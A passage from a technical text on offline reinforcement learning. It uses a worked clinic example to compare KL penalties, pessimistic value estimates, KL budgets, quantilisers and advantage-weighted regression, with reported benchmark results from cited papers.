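SARSA's Q is good enough for locomotion but fails in the mazes, scoring almost nothing on the four larger ones. The behaviour policy's Q is low at a position from which that policy usually failed, even if a better policy could succeed from there. Kostrikov and colleagues make the same argument for looking several decisions ahead.

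Garg and colleagues got the extreme Q-learning scores by using the same settings for every task in a group. When they tuned the settings to each task, the averages rose to 83.7, 70.2 and 72.9. The fixed-setting scores are more relevant because someone who has only a log can't run a policy to see which settings work.

Implicit Q-learning is also sensitive to its settings. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high value of τ reduced its total return by 16.2 per cent, and leaving rewards unnormalised reduced it by 17.2 per cent. The second result is unsurprising, since the effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the rewards.

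No single target is best on every task. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, paired value methods with three ways of turning values into a policy. On a large maze, the best pairing with implicit Q-learning scored 24, while every pairing with SARSA scored zero. On a simulated cheetah task, SARSA did better, with a best score of 131 against 101 for implicit Q-learning. They also found that how values were turned into a policy often mattered more than the choice of value method.

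Implicit Q-learning remains in use. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches it as a way to improve on logged behaviour without maximising over unsupported actions. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses its expectile loss with two Q estimates, taking the smaller one for each action. With τ above 0.5, the expectile is higher than the average, although the paper describes it as more conservative. The method is cautious because it keeps to logged actions and takes the smaller estimate.

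However, keeping to logged actions would not have helped the clinic with D. The log contains ten D records, so SARSA, implicit Q-learning and extreme Q-learning would all still use the estimate of 4.0. These methods prevent extrapolation to actions that nobody took, but they do not reduce noise in the estimated values of actions that the doctors rarely took.

### Lowering estimates that few records support

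Pessimism deals with this noise by subtracting more from estimates based on fewer records. For the table below, we subtract 10/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of records behind it, and then form the Gibbs policy at β = 0.5. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 5, the deduction is two standard errors.

| Treatment | Records | Raw estimate | Deduction | Lowered estimate | Share of patients, raw | Share of patients, lowered |
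|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 9.8% | 43.5% |
| B | 300 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 13.3% | 42.1% |
| C | 90 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| D | 10 | 4.0 | 3.16 | 0.84 | 66.0% | 1.2% |

The policy based on the lowered estimates has a true value of 1.34, compared with 0.85 for the policy based on the raw estimates and 1.235 for the doctors' own policy. The deduction doesn't have to correct D's estimate fully, and the lowered estimate of 0.84 is still above the true value of 0.5. But it no longer stands out from the others, so D's small reference probability keeps D rare.

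Unlike the KL penalty, the deduction shrinks as records accumulate. With a million records in the same proportions, D's deduction would fall to 0.1, and its estimate would be reliable enough for the policy to use.

Pessimism also penalises good treatments that have few records. C is the best treatment, but the penalty lowers its estimated value by more than a point, leaving it level with B. With correct values, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.5 would give C to 32 per cent of patients and have a value of 1.51.

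The policy's value also depends on the size of the deduction. Subtracting 5/√n gives a policy worth 1.30, while 20/√n gives 1.24 and 40/√n gives 1.13, which is worse than making no change. As the deduction grows, the policy moves towards giving everyone A, because A has the most records. The clinic can't see these true values, so it has to set the deduction from what it knows about the noise in its rewards.

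### Why the loss can shrink as 1/n

Without a KL penalty, the loss from estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Several recent papers prove that with a KL penalty, the loss in penalised score can shrink as 1/n, so four times as much data cuts it to a quarter.

Two treatments are enough to show why. Suppose the reference uses each half the time, and the log can't tell whether the first is better than the second by Δ or worse by Δ. The sensible compromise is to keep using each half the time. Without a penalty, this loses Δ/2 whichever treatment is better. With a penalty, the best policy would itself have used both treatments, so the compromise loses only

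β · log cosh(Δ/(2β))

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. When Δ is small compared with β, this is about Δ²/(8β). When Δ is large, it is close to Δ/2, as before.

The smallest gap we can reliably detect from a log is roughly σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and n is the number of records of each treatment. With σ = 5 and n = 400, that gap is 0.25, and the compromise loses 0.125 without a penalty and 0.008 with β = 1. With n = 1,600, the losses fall to 0.063 and 0.002.

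Liu uses this formula to prove that no method can do fundamentally better, even one that can choose which actions to sample. For more than two actions, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the two candidate Gibbs policies, rescaled to sum to one, as the best compromise. In the other direction, Liu shows that errors in Q turn the optimal policy π* into one proportional to π*·exp(error/β). The loss becomes quadratic in the error once the error falls below β. For a target loss of ε, the number of samples needed therefore grows as

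1 / (ε · max(ε, β))

This is 1/ε² when ε is larger than β, and 1/(βε) when it is smaller.

The log also has to cover the actions that the optimal penalised policy takes. The usual condition, *single-policy concentrability*, limits the largest ratio between how often that policy takes an action in a state and how often the log's policy does. At the clinic, with correct values, the ratio is largest for C, at 2.0 when β = 1 and 3.5 when β = 0.5. It is 11.1 for a policy of always giving C. A weaker penalty therefore needs better coverage from the log. According to Liu, the matching rate for offline single decisions is the formula above multiplied by the number of actions and by this ratio.

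A penalty can have a fast rate and still protect poorly against inflated estimates. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a 1/ε rate for the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref‖π). Yet at β = 1 the policy trained with that penalty gives D to most of the clinic's patients. The rate describes how quickly the loss falls as the log grows, and the clinic's log still has only ten records of D.

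### Sequences of decisions, with and without pessimism

Hao and colleagues extend the 1/n result to Q-learning with a fixed number of decisions, H. Their basic method works through the log one trajectory at a time. At each record it moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards the reward plus the soft value of the next state, using smaller steps as records of that action accumulate. It then returns the Gibbs policy. Up to logarithmic factors, its penalised loss after K trajectories is at most a constant times

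exp(H(H+1)/β) · H⁷ · S · A · C / (β·K)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and C is the concentrability ratio. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The exponential factor can make this guarantee useless. With ten decisions and β = 1, the factor is about 10⁴⁸. Raising β to 10 reduces it to about 60,000.

The pessimistic version subtracts an amount proportional to 1/√n from each target, where n is the number of visits to that state and action. It starts every estimate at zero and ignores any update that would lower an estimate. With high probability, no estimate then exceeds the true optimal value. The bound for this version has no exponential factor and one fewer factor of H.

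The clinic example shows why pessimism helps the proof. At β = 1, overestimating the value of D by 3.5 raises the state's soft value by 0.135, while underestimating it by 3.5 lowers the soft value by only 0.004. The optimal policy rarely chooses D, so the error averaged over that policy's actions has size 0.016 in both cases. In general, underestimates can't lower the soft value by more than their average size under the optimal policy, so a log that covers the optimal policy is enough to control them.

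Overestimates can exceed that average, as D's does, because the learned policy chooses the overrated action often. Without pessimism, Hao and colleagues therefore have to bound the ratio between the learned and optimal policies. This bound contributes a factor of exp(2L/β) when L decisions are left, and multiplying these factors over all H decisions gives exp(H(H+1)/β).

These results assume finite tables of states and actions, independent trajectories and a known bound on rewards. Even the better bound is far from a practical guide to sample size. With H = 10, 100 states, four actions, a concentrability of 2 and β = 10, it requires 80 million trajectories to guarantee a loss below 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, before counting constants and logarithms. The method without pessimism may not suffer an exponential loss, since a better proof might remove the exponential factor from its bound.

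Liu comes closer to determining how much data is needed when transitions are random and future rewards are discounted. Here H is 1/(1−γ), the expected length of a path. Liu's method, *pessimistic soft value iteration*, estimates the rewards and transitions from the log, subtracts a penalty from each action's value and solves the soft Bellman equations. Actions with no records in the log get a value of zero.

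The resulting policy is exactly optimal for a problem with slightly lower rewards. Let Z be the total reduction in reward along a path. If no reduction is negative, the penalised loss is at most twice the average of min(Z, Z²/β) over the optimal policy's paths. This bound gives both the slow and the fast rate, and it depends only on states and actions that the optimal policy visits.

For logs whose mix of states and actions is fixed in advance, every method needs a number of samples that grows at least as

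N · C · H³ / (ε · max(ε, β))

on some problems, where N is the number of state-action pairs and ε is small. Liu's method matches this, up to logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4H. At such high temperatures the optimal policy can't make any action more than about twice as likely as the reference does, so the matching bounds apply only to modest changes in behaviour. At lower temperatures, Liu proves a rate with H⁴ instead of H³, or with H³ once every relevant action has enough records.

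For actions with the same number of records, the matching method applies a larger penalty to those whose outcomes vary more. Liu simulated this penalty and a simpler one that depends only on the record count and H. As H grew, losses rose roughly as H² with the variance-aware penalty and H³ with the simpler one. The method without any penalty did better than both on these problems.

When the reference policy generated the logs, the guarantee needs no separate coverage assumption, but it is much weaker. At β = 1.4H, the sample size in Liu's bound grows roughly as (1/ε)^5.3, so halving the loss could take up to 39 times as much data.

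### When unadjusted estimates fail

Liu also constructs problems where the method without pessimism fails on logged data. To see how, suppose the doctors make a single treatment decision for each of 1,000 patients. They give half the patients a main treatment, which succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and spread the other half over 500 rare treatments, each of which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the doctors' policy has an expected reward of 0.625.

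Each rare treatment has about one record on average. Nearly a quarter of them will have at least one record and only successes, so their estimated value is 1. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy gives rare treatments to about three quarters of patients, and nearly all of these patients get a treatment whose records are all successes by chance. The policy's value is about 0.56, which is worse than making no change.

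Subtracting 1/√n from each estimate reverses this. The estimate for a rare treatment with one success falls from 1 to 0, while the main treatment's falls only from 0.75 to 0.705. Almost everyone now gets the main treatment, and the policy is worth about 0.75. The KL penalty can't achieve this at the same temperature because the rare treatments, though individually unlikely under the reference policy, together make up half of its probability.

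In Liu's version, the number of rare actions grows with the size of the log, so a larger log never makes their estimates reliable. For temperatures below roughly H/log n, where n is now the size of the whole log, the unadjusted method loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible return however large the log gets, while the pessimistic method's loss goes to zero. If the problem stayed fixed as the log grew, each rare action would eventually have enough records for the unadjusted estimates to work as well.

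The failure comes from uneven sampling. Liu proves that the unadjusted method has the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner can sample every action equally often, as with a simulator. Liu does not know whether pessimism is needed on logged data at high temperatures. The case for pessimism is strong when the temperature is low and many actions are rarely seen.

### What the fast rates leave out

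All of these rates are for the shortfall in penalised score, and a policy with a small shortfall can still have a poor true return. At β = 5, the doctors' existing policy is within 0.012 of the best penalised score, so a clinic could meet a target of 0.02 without any data by keeping that policy. But its true return is 1.235, compared with 2.0 for always giving C.

Hao and colleagues raise the same concern about their own bound. Raising β in proportion to H² would keep the exponential factor small but push the optimal policy towards the reference policy, until the reference alone met the target.

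Lowering β brings the penalised optimum closer to the policy with the highest true return, but loses the fast rate. The Gibbs policy's value falls short of the best action's by at most β·log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of that action. For C this is 2.41β, so β must be about 0.04 for the bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. The fast rate begins only once errors in Q are below β. With a standard deviation of 5, bringing C's standard error down to 0.04 would take about 14,500 records of C, and the clinic has 90. In general, Liu shows that a learner who shrinks β along with the target loss ε, to approximate the highest true return, again needs data in proportion to 1/ε².

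## Setting the penalty or the KL budget

The clinic can keep a new policy close to the doctors' by fixing β, the penalty per nat of divergence, or by setting a limit ε on the divergence and working out the β it implies. Both methods give a Gibbs policy, but errors in the estimates affect them differently.

### From a limit to a temperature

With a limit, the task is to maximise E_π[Q] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε. For any positive β, every policy within the limit satisfies

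E_π[Q] ≤ E_π[Q] + β·(ε − KL(π‖π_ref)) ≤ βε + β·log E_ref[exp(Q/β)]

The first inequality holds because the added term cannot be negative within the limit. The second holds because no policy's penalised score exceeds the soft value, β·log Z. The right-hand side, known as the *dual function* g(β), is therefore a ceiling on the value of every permitted policy, and we want the lowest ceiling. Its derivative is

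g′(β) = ε − KL(π_β‖π_ref)

where π_β is the Gibbs policy at temperature β. Where this derivative is zero, the Gibbs policy uses exactly ε nats and both inequalities become equalities, so no permitted policy has a higher estimated value. The second derivative is the variance of Q under π_β divided by β³. This is never negative, so g is convex and a simple one-dimensional search finds its minimum.

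For a limit of 0.279 nats at the clinic, g is 2.04 at β = 0.5, 1.71 at β = 1 and 1.89 at β = 2. The minimum is at β = 1, where g equals the estimated value of the Gibbs policy. A limit of 4.61 nats or more permits always giving D, and β falls to zero.

Peters and colleagues used an early form of this dual in relative entropy policy search. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) favour a limit because rewards and KL divergences have an arbitrary relative scale, which makes a good β hard to guess. If the clinic doubled all its scores, the β implied by a fixed limit would double too, and the policy would stay the same. The limit must still be chosen. Peters and colleagues note that its size depends on the problem and the number of samples, and that too large a limit can destroy the policy.

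A KL limit also restricts the effect of very large estimation errors better than a fixed β does. If D's estimate were 10 instead of 4, a limit of 0.279 nats would raise β to about 3.1 and give D to about 15 per cent of patients, compared with 98 per cent if β were fixed at 1.

Small errors have the opposite effect. Suppose A, B and C all have estimates of 1.00 and D has 1.01. At β = 1 the policy hardly changes, but with a KL budget of 0.279 nats the learner again gives D to 15 per cent of patients, because it uses the whole budget however little it gains. This does little harm if the reward is complete, but it could do a lot if D has a side effect that the reward omits.

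### Why estimated value cannot choose β

A finer sweep of β shows where the clinic's policy stops improving.

| β | Patients given D | KL from the doctors' policy | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.014 | 1.347 | 1.261 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.038 | 1.403 | 1.270 |
| 1.5 | 5.8% | 0.081 | 1.478 | 1.274 |
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.279 | 1.711 | 1.254 |
| 0.75 | 26.4% | 0.734 | 2.096 | 1.174 |
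| 0.5 | 66.0% | 2.499 | 3.155 | 0.846 |

True value peaks near β = 1.5, while estimated value keeps rising as β falls. Estimated value would rise this way with any set of estimates, because its derivative with respect to β under the Gibbs policy is minus the variance of Q under that policy, divided by β². The penalised score also rises as β falls, since its derivative is minus the KL divergence. Choosing β to maximise either measure therefore leads to β = 0 and the greedy policy.

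A second clinic where D really is worth 4.0 could have an identical log, and so the same estimated values as in the table. Its best β would be zero, but we couldn't distinguish it from the first clinic using the estimates alone.

Knowing how noisy the rewards are helps in choosing β. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 5, D's average over 10 patients has a standard error of 1.58. The clinic might decide that an error of two standard errors, or 3.16, should multiply D's odds by at most 5. An error of δ multiplies the odds by exp(δ/β), so β must be at least 3.16/log 5, or about 2. D's actual error is 3.5, slightly more than the clinic allowed for, so at this β it multiplies the odds by about 6.

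If the clinic adjusted its estimates pessimistically, it could reasonably use a smaller β. It could also compare values of β on separate records, although the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative) shrinks as the policy moves away from the doctors' policy.

### What a given number of nats allows

A limit in nats says little to a hospital manager, who would rather know how common a dangerous treatment could become. Suppose an event has probability p under the reference and q under the new policy. Then

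KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log[(1−q)/(1−p)]

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The inequality holds because merging the actions into two groups, those in the event and those outside it, cannot increase the divergence. Equality holds when the new policy keeps the reference's proportions within each group, so a policy can reach the bound. The table gives the largest q that each limit allows.

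| Probability under the reference | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 4 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 36% | 93% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 51% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 34% | 76% |

A KL budget of about 3.9 nats is enough to raise an action's probability from 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy to 1 in 2. Making an event certain requires log(1/p) nats, where p is its probability under the reference policy, so 10 nats can make an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 certain.

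The inequality implies that q is at most (ε + log 2)/log(1/p), so making an event rarer under the reference increases the guaranteed protection only logarithmically. With a KL budget of 1 nat, making an event a hundred times rarer, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, lowers its worst-case probability only from 16 to 9.5 per cent.

These worst cases arise only if the estimates strongly favour the event. They still matter when only logged data is available, because estimates are least reliable for rare actions.

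### Limits on the average, on each decision and on the total

With many kinds of patient, the clinic must also decide how to combine the divergences. Abdolmaleki and colleagues limit the average over states, so the dual becomes

g(β) = βε + β·E_s[ log E_ref[exp(Q(s,a)/β)] ]

Minimising it gives a single β for all states. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) also constrain an average in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, because constraining each state separately could require infinitely many constraints.

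A single β makes the estimated gain from an extra nat of divergence the same in every state. This is efficient if the estimates are right, but it concentrates divergence in the states where the estimates differ most between actions, and some of those differences will be errors. Suppose the clinic sees 100 equally common types of patient. For 99 types, all four treatments have the same estimate, and the remaining type has the estimates from the running example. Under an average limit of 0.025 nats, the whole budget goes to that one type, which receives 2.5 nats. The resulting β is 0.5, and 66 per cent of those patients get D. If each type had its own limit of 0.025 nats, only about 3.1 per cent of them would get D.

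The average also depends on which states it covers. A learner usually averages over logged states, but a new policy may lead patients into states the log rarely contains, so a small average over the log does not guarantee a small divergence in the states patients will reach.

Limiting the divergence at each decision prevents this concentration, but the divergences add up over a sequence. With discounting, Han and colleagues derive a total of 1/(1−γ) times the average divergence over the states the new policy visits. If γ = 0.99, an average of 0.1 nats per decision adds up to 10 nats.

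Risk can depend heavily on whether a KL limit applies to each decision or to the whole episode. Suppose an episode has 100 decisions, and at each one the reference policy takes a dangerous action with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance of taking it at least once is about 1 per cent. A limit of 0.1 nats at every decision lets the action's probability rise to 2.3 per cent each time, which raises the chance of taking it at least once to 90 per cent. If the limit of 0.1 nats applied to the whole episode, that chance could rise to only about 8 per cent.

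A limit on the total KL bounds how likely a disaster becomes over a patient's whole treatment. However, the policy can use the whole allowance at a single decision, much as the Mixtral teacher used most of its budget to establish silence. A clinic worried about both the overall risk and a large departure at one decision could cap the KL at each decision as well as the total.

### Capping every probability ratio

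A more direct safeguard is to cap how many times more likely any action can become. The *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks actions by estimated value, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together hold a fraction f of the reference's probability, and samples among them in proportion to that probability. No action or group of actions then becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the reference. Among all policies that obey this cap, the quantiliser has the highest estimated value.

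For f = 0.1 at the clinic, the top tenth of the doctors' probability consists of 0.01 from D and 0.09 from C. The quantiliser therefore gives D to 10 per cent of patients and C to the other 90 per cent. Its true value is 1.85, and its divergence from the doctors' policy is log 10, or 2.30 nats. A Gibbs policy with the same divergence gives D to about 62 per cent of patients and has a true value of 0.88.

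The Gibbs policy has its own cap of exp(R/β), where R is the range of the estimates. For a cap of 10 when R is 3, the clinic needs β = 1.3. This policy gives D to 7.5 per cent of patients, slightly fewer than the quantiliser does, but it gives C to only 15 per cent. Its true value is 1.27. The exponential formula approaches its cap only for the highest-rated actions, whereas the quantiliser raises the probability of every action in the top tenth by the full factor.

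An inflated estimate for D can also loosen the Gibbs cap, whereas the quantiliser's cap stays at 10 however wrong the estimates are. An event with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most one in 100,000 under this quantiliser. A KL limit of 2.30 nats alone would allow the same event to reach 20 per cent.

The quantiliser did well here partly because C ranked just below D and filled most of the top tenth. With f = 0.01, it would have given D to everyone. It also ignores differences in value within the top fraction, so it would treat C and D the same even if the clinic had excellent evidence that one was far better. Caps on single decisions multiply over a sequence. With a cap of 2 at each of 10 decisions, some paths can become 1,024 times as likely, so a guarantee for whole episodes requires a cap on whole paths.

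### The price of closeness

Every positive β reduces expected value, even when the estimates are perfect. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, if the behaviour policy sometimes takes suboptimal actions, the policy that maximises a KL-penalised objective has a strictly lower expected value than the best action. The proof uses the fact that the Gibbs policy never removes an action that the reference allows, so inferior actions always lower the average.

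The theorem shows that there is a loss but not how large it is. If the clinic knew all the true values, its Gibbs policy at β = 1 would still give A to 45 per cent of patients and be worth 1.36, compared with 2.0 for always giving C. At β = 0.1 the loss would shrink to 0.01. The loss therefore matters most when β is large and the best action is rare in the log.

The same paper tested the effect on a task with two-dimensional actions. The value of an action was minus its squared distance from (0, 0), and the 10,000 logged actions clustered around (2, 2). Each of the three forms of imitation penalty tested produced a policy that settled between the cluster and the best point, as the Gibbs formula predicts. Because the logged actions had a variance of 1 in each direction, the formula puts the policy's centre at 2β/(β+2) in each coordinate, or 0.67 at β = 1. The policy's expected value is then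 −1.56, compared with −10 for the logged behaviour and 0 for the best action, so it captures most of the available improvement.

Proximal action replacement, the paper's remedy, changes which actions the policy imitates. Halfway through training, the learner starts to replace some logged actions with proposals from a slowly updated copy of its policy. It replaces a logged action when the proposal lies closer than that action to the direction in which estimated value rises fastest. It also gives less weight to proposals whose estimated values are far from the average for the state.

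On nine simulated locomotion datasets, the change raised the average score of TD3+BC, a method that penalises squared distance from logged actions, from 75.3 to 87.7. Averaged over four methods, the gains were 7.5 points on the most mixed data and 4.4 on data that included expert runs. This pattern would be expected if staying close to the logged actions lowers scores more when those actions are worse. The comparison kept each method's published settings, so it does not show how much a smaller penalty alone would have raised the scores.

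Without the down-weighting of unusual proposals, TD3+BC's average fell to 74.3, below that of the original method. Much of the drop came from the datasets with expert runs. Weakening the penalty for departing from logged behaviour therefore helped only when the method had another safeguard against unreliable estimates.

### Penalties that adjust themselves

Several methods recompute the penalty during training. MPO, a method by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, minimises the dual at each update to find β, forms the Gibbs policy and trains a neural network to imitate it. They used the same optimisation settings in all their experiments, apart from the number of samples collected between updates, and learning was stable across 18 simulated control tasks. In an ablation, they replaced the self-adjusting KL limit with a manually set bonus for randomness. This version performed well with the right bonus,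 but they had to tune the bonus separately for each task.

This is good evidence that a KL limit transfers between tasks more easily than a fixed penalty weight. It doesn't show that the method is safe on a fixed log. MPO gathers new data and updates its reference policy as it learns, so its ε limits only the size of each step.

Later methods also limit the KL divergence. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) does so because the temperature is hard to tune, and *V-MPO* (2019) turns the dual into a loss for learning the temperature. *FLAG* (2026) uses the same KL-limited step with a more flexible kind of policy.

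Han and colleagues designed their method, ACPO, for fixed logs. It rewards randomness with a fixed weight α and requires the policy's actions to have an average log-probability of at least ε under a model of the behaviour policy. The best policy then has the form

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s)^(λ/α) · exp(Q(s,a)/α)

where π_b is the behaviour model and λ is the multiplier on the constraint. When λ equals α, this is the usual Gibbs policy. When λ is zero, the formula ignores how common each action was, and when λ is very large, it favours the most common actions. After each training step, the learner updates λ by

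λ ← max(0, λ − step size × (average log π_b − ε))

If the policy's actions are too unlikely under the behaviour model, λ rises. If they are more likely than required, λ falls.

At the clinic with α = 1, setting λ to 0 gives D to 79 per cent of patients, while setting it to 1 gives D to 13 per cent, as before. With λ = 2, D's share falls to 0.4 per cent, but A's rises to 68 per cent and the policy's true value is 1.18, below the doctors' 1.235. A stronger constraint of this kind pushes patients towards whatever the doctors did most often, rather than simply returning the clinic to the doctors' policy.

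ACPO did well on standard offline benchmarks but did not always have the best results. Each number below is a total over several tasks, listed with the best competing method's total.

| Benchmark | ACPO | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 tasks) | 802.7 | 798.3 |
| Mazes (6 tasks) | 432.0 | 450.8 |
| Kitchen (2 tasks) | 136.5 | 134.6 |
| NeoRL2 (7 tasks modelled on real applications) | 512.2 | 448.6 |

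The NeoRL2 result is the most impressive, although it rests on only three runs per task. On NeoRL2's simulated blood-glucose task, ACPO scored 94.9, against 75.1 for plain imitation. Han and colleagues also compared the adaptive λ with three fixed values on six datasets, keeping the rest of the method the same. The adaptive version did best overall, which is more direct evidence for adjusting λ during training than the comparison with other methods.

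But someone using ACPO still has to choose a target, ε, in place of λ. Han and colleagues set ε to −5.0 for one simulated robot, −0.7 for another and −0.2 for a third.

They also report that λ often rose early in training and then declined, which they attribute to improving value estimates. That may be right, but the update for λ depends only on how likely the policy's actions are under the behaviour model, not on how accurate the values are. Training also doesn't always improve value estimates, since D's would stay wrong however long the clinic trained on the same ten records.

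*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to removing manual tuning. Its method, ASPC, learns the weight on TD3+BC's squared-distance penalty. It makes a trial update to the policy, then adjusts the weight according to how that update changed the estimated values and the distance from logged actions. The adjustment penalises weights that cause sudden changes in either.

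ASPC used a single configuration for 39 datasets and scored 35 per cent higher on average than its baseline. It averaged 82.1 on locomotion tasks, slightly above the 81.2 scored by ReBRAC, a strong method tuned separately for each dataset. On harder mazes ASPC scored 74.5, while ReBRAC scored 76.8 and another method with fixed settings scored 78.7. Someone who cannot test policies would reasonably prefer ASPC's single configuration to settings tuned for each dataset.

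A sudden rise in estimated value is a useful warning. The clinic would see one when lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the estimate from 1.71 to 3.15. But the same jump would occur if D's true value were 4.0, so a rule that slows such jumps also delays real improvements.

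## Turning the formula into a policy that can run

The clinic's Gibbs policy is easy to compute by hand because Z is a sum over four treatments. When actions are continuous or very numerous, Z becomes an integral or an enormous sum. One simulated robot hand discussed below has 30 control signals, so trying every combination of just ten settings for each would take 10³⁰ evaluations of Q for a single state. The learner also needs a policy for states that the log doesn't contain. It usually gets one by training a neural network that maps a state to a distribution over actions.

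The network can represent only some distributions. In continuous control, it typically outputs a bell curve for each control signal. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a policy has a single peak. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, the policy tends to average the two routes and favour the unsafe actions in between. If the network cannot match the Gibbs policy exactly, the learner has to use the closest distribution the network can represent, and closeness can be defined in more than one way.

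### Weighted regression

A widely used approach takes the Gibbs policy π* as a target and looks for the network policy π_θ that minimises KL(π*‖π_θ), averaged over the logged states. In one state, this divergence is

KL(π*‖π_θ) = Σ_a π*(a|s) log π*(a|s) − Σ_a π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s)

The first sum does not depend on the network, so the learner only has to maximise the second. Substituting the formula for π* turns it into

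Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · [exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)] · log π_θ(a|s)

This is an average over actions drawn from the reference policy. If the reference is the behaviour policy, the logged actions are already such draws, and the learner needs no model of the doctors and no sum over all possible actions. In practice it replaces Q with the advantage A, drops Z, and maximises the average over the log of

exp(A(s,a)/β) · log π_θ(a|s)

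This is ordinary imitation in which some records count more than others. At the clinic with β = 1, each record of D counts 20 times as much as each record of A. A network that can output any four probabilities then gives D to 13 per cent of patients, the same share as the formula gives.

Four methods share this loss and differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) introduced MARWIL. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derived a similar method from a constraint on KL divergence. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) and *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other two.

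| Method | Source of the advantage | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| MARWIL | Recorded return minus a fitted state value, rescaled by its typical size | Exponential |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Return, partly estimated, minus a fitted state value | Exponential, with a maximum |
| AWAC | Learned Q of the current policy, minus the state's value | Exponential |
| Critic-regularised regression | Learned Q of the current policy, minus its average or maximum over sampled actions | Exponential with a maximum of 20, or simply 1 for a positive advantage and 0 otherwise |

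(Implicit Q-learning also trains its policy by exponentially weighted regression.)

Using recorded returns is simple and can work well. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, plain imitation earned 2,710 points per episode, while MARWIL earned 9,492 at the strongest weighting tested. But a recorded return includes luck, so exponentiating it favours risky actions, just as reweighting whole trajectories does.

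Wang, Novikov and colleagues give a small example. One action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and makes up two thirds of the log, and the other always gives 0.9. With return-based weights, the fitted policy favours the risky action at every temperature, because the odds for that action are exp(0.1/β) + exp(−0.9/β), which never falls below 1.38. With a correct Q, the odds are 2·exp(−0.4/β), so the policy favours the better action once β is below about 0.58. A learned Q also averages over random outcomes, but it introduces the estimation errors described earlier.

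### Clipping, filtering and the missing normaliser

Exponential weights can become so large that a few records dominate training. With β = 1, the clinic's weighted log of 1,000 records has an effective sample size of 388. With β = 0.5 it drops to 23, because the ten records of D supply two thirds of the weight. Peng and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable.

Capping the weights also changes the policy. The table shows the policy that exact fitting would give at the clinic with weights capped at 20, the maximum used in critic-regularised regression.

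| Weights | Patients given D | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 1 | 13.0% | 1.254 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 66.0% | 0.846 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5, maximum of 20 | 14.2% | 1.372 |
| 1 or 0, first pass | 2.5% | 1.588 |
| 1 or 0, second pass | 10.0% | 1.850 |
| 1 or 0, third pass | 100% | 0.500 |

At β = 0.5, capping the weight at 20 has the same effect as treating every advantage above 1.5 as 1.5. The cap is meant for numerical stability, but it also limits the damage from D's inflated estimate. It would limit D's weight in the same way if D really were worth 4.0.

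The binary version starts well because it ignores the size of an advantage, so D gets no more weight than B or C. However, the method measures advantages against the current policy, so the baseline rises as the policy improves. After the first pass, the policy's estimated value is 1.675, which rules out B. After the second it is 2.2, which rules out C and leaves only D. Exponential weights don't drift this way for fixed Q, because changing the baseline doesn't change the Gibbs policy.

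On simulated control tasks, neither version was consistently better. The binary version scored 860 on a pole swing-up task, compared with 664 for the exponential one. On a humanoid running task, the binary version scored 412 and the exponential one 586. Wang, Novikov and colleagues suggest that strict filtering helps on simple tasks but leaves too little data on hard ones. On the running task, the filter kept only 10 to 12 per cent of the logged actions.

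All four methods normally leave out Z(s). Wang, Xiong and colleagues show that this changes how much each state counts in training, but not the target policy within any state. A network that can fit every state perfectly reaches the same policy either way, but a limited network has to compromise between states and fits those with large weights more closely. At β = 0.5, leaving out Z makes the clinic's records count 3.6 times as much, relative to a state where every treatment has the same estimate. States where estimates differ widely therefore count more in training, even if the differences come from errors.

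The effect would be much larger without the baseline. If one state's values were all 5 points higher than another's, exponentiating Q itself at β = 1 would give the higher-valued state's records 148 times the weight, even though the actions differed in value by the same amounts in both states. This helps explain why performance got noticeably worse when Peng and colleagues removed the baseline from their method.

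Nair and colleagues tried to restore Z by estimating it from ten sampled actions. In their tasks, a simulated five-fingered hand learned first from human demonstrations and then from further practice.

| Task | Success with estimated Z | Success without Z |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 84% | 98% |
| Opening a door | 0% | 95% |
| Moving an object | 0% | 54% |

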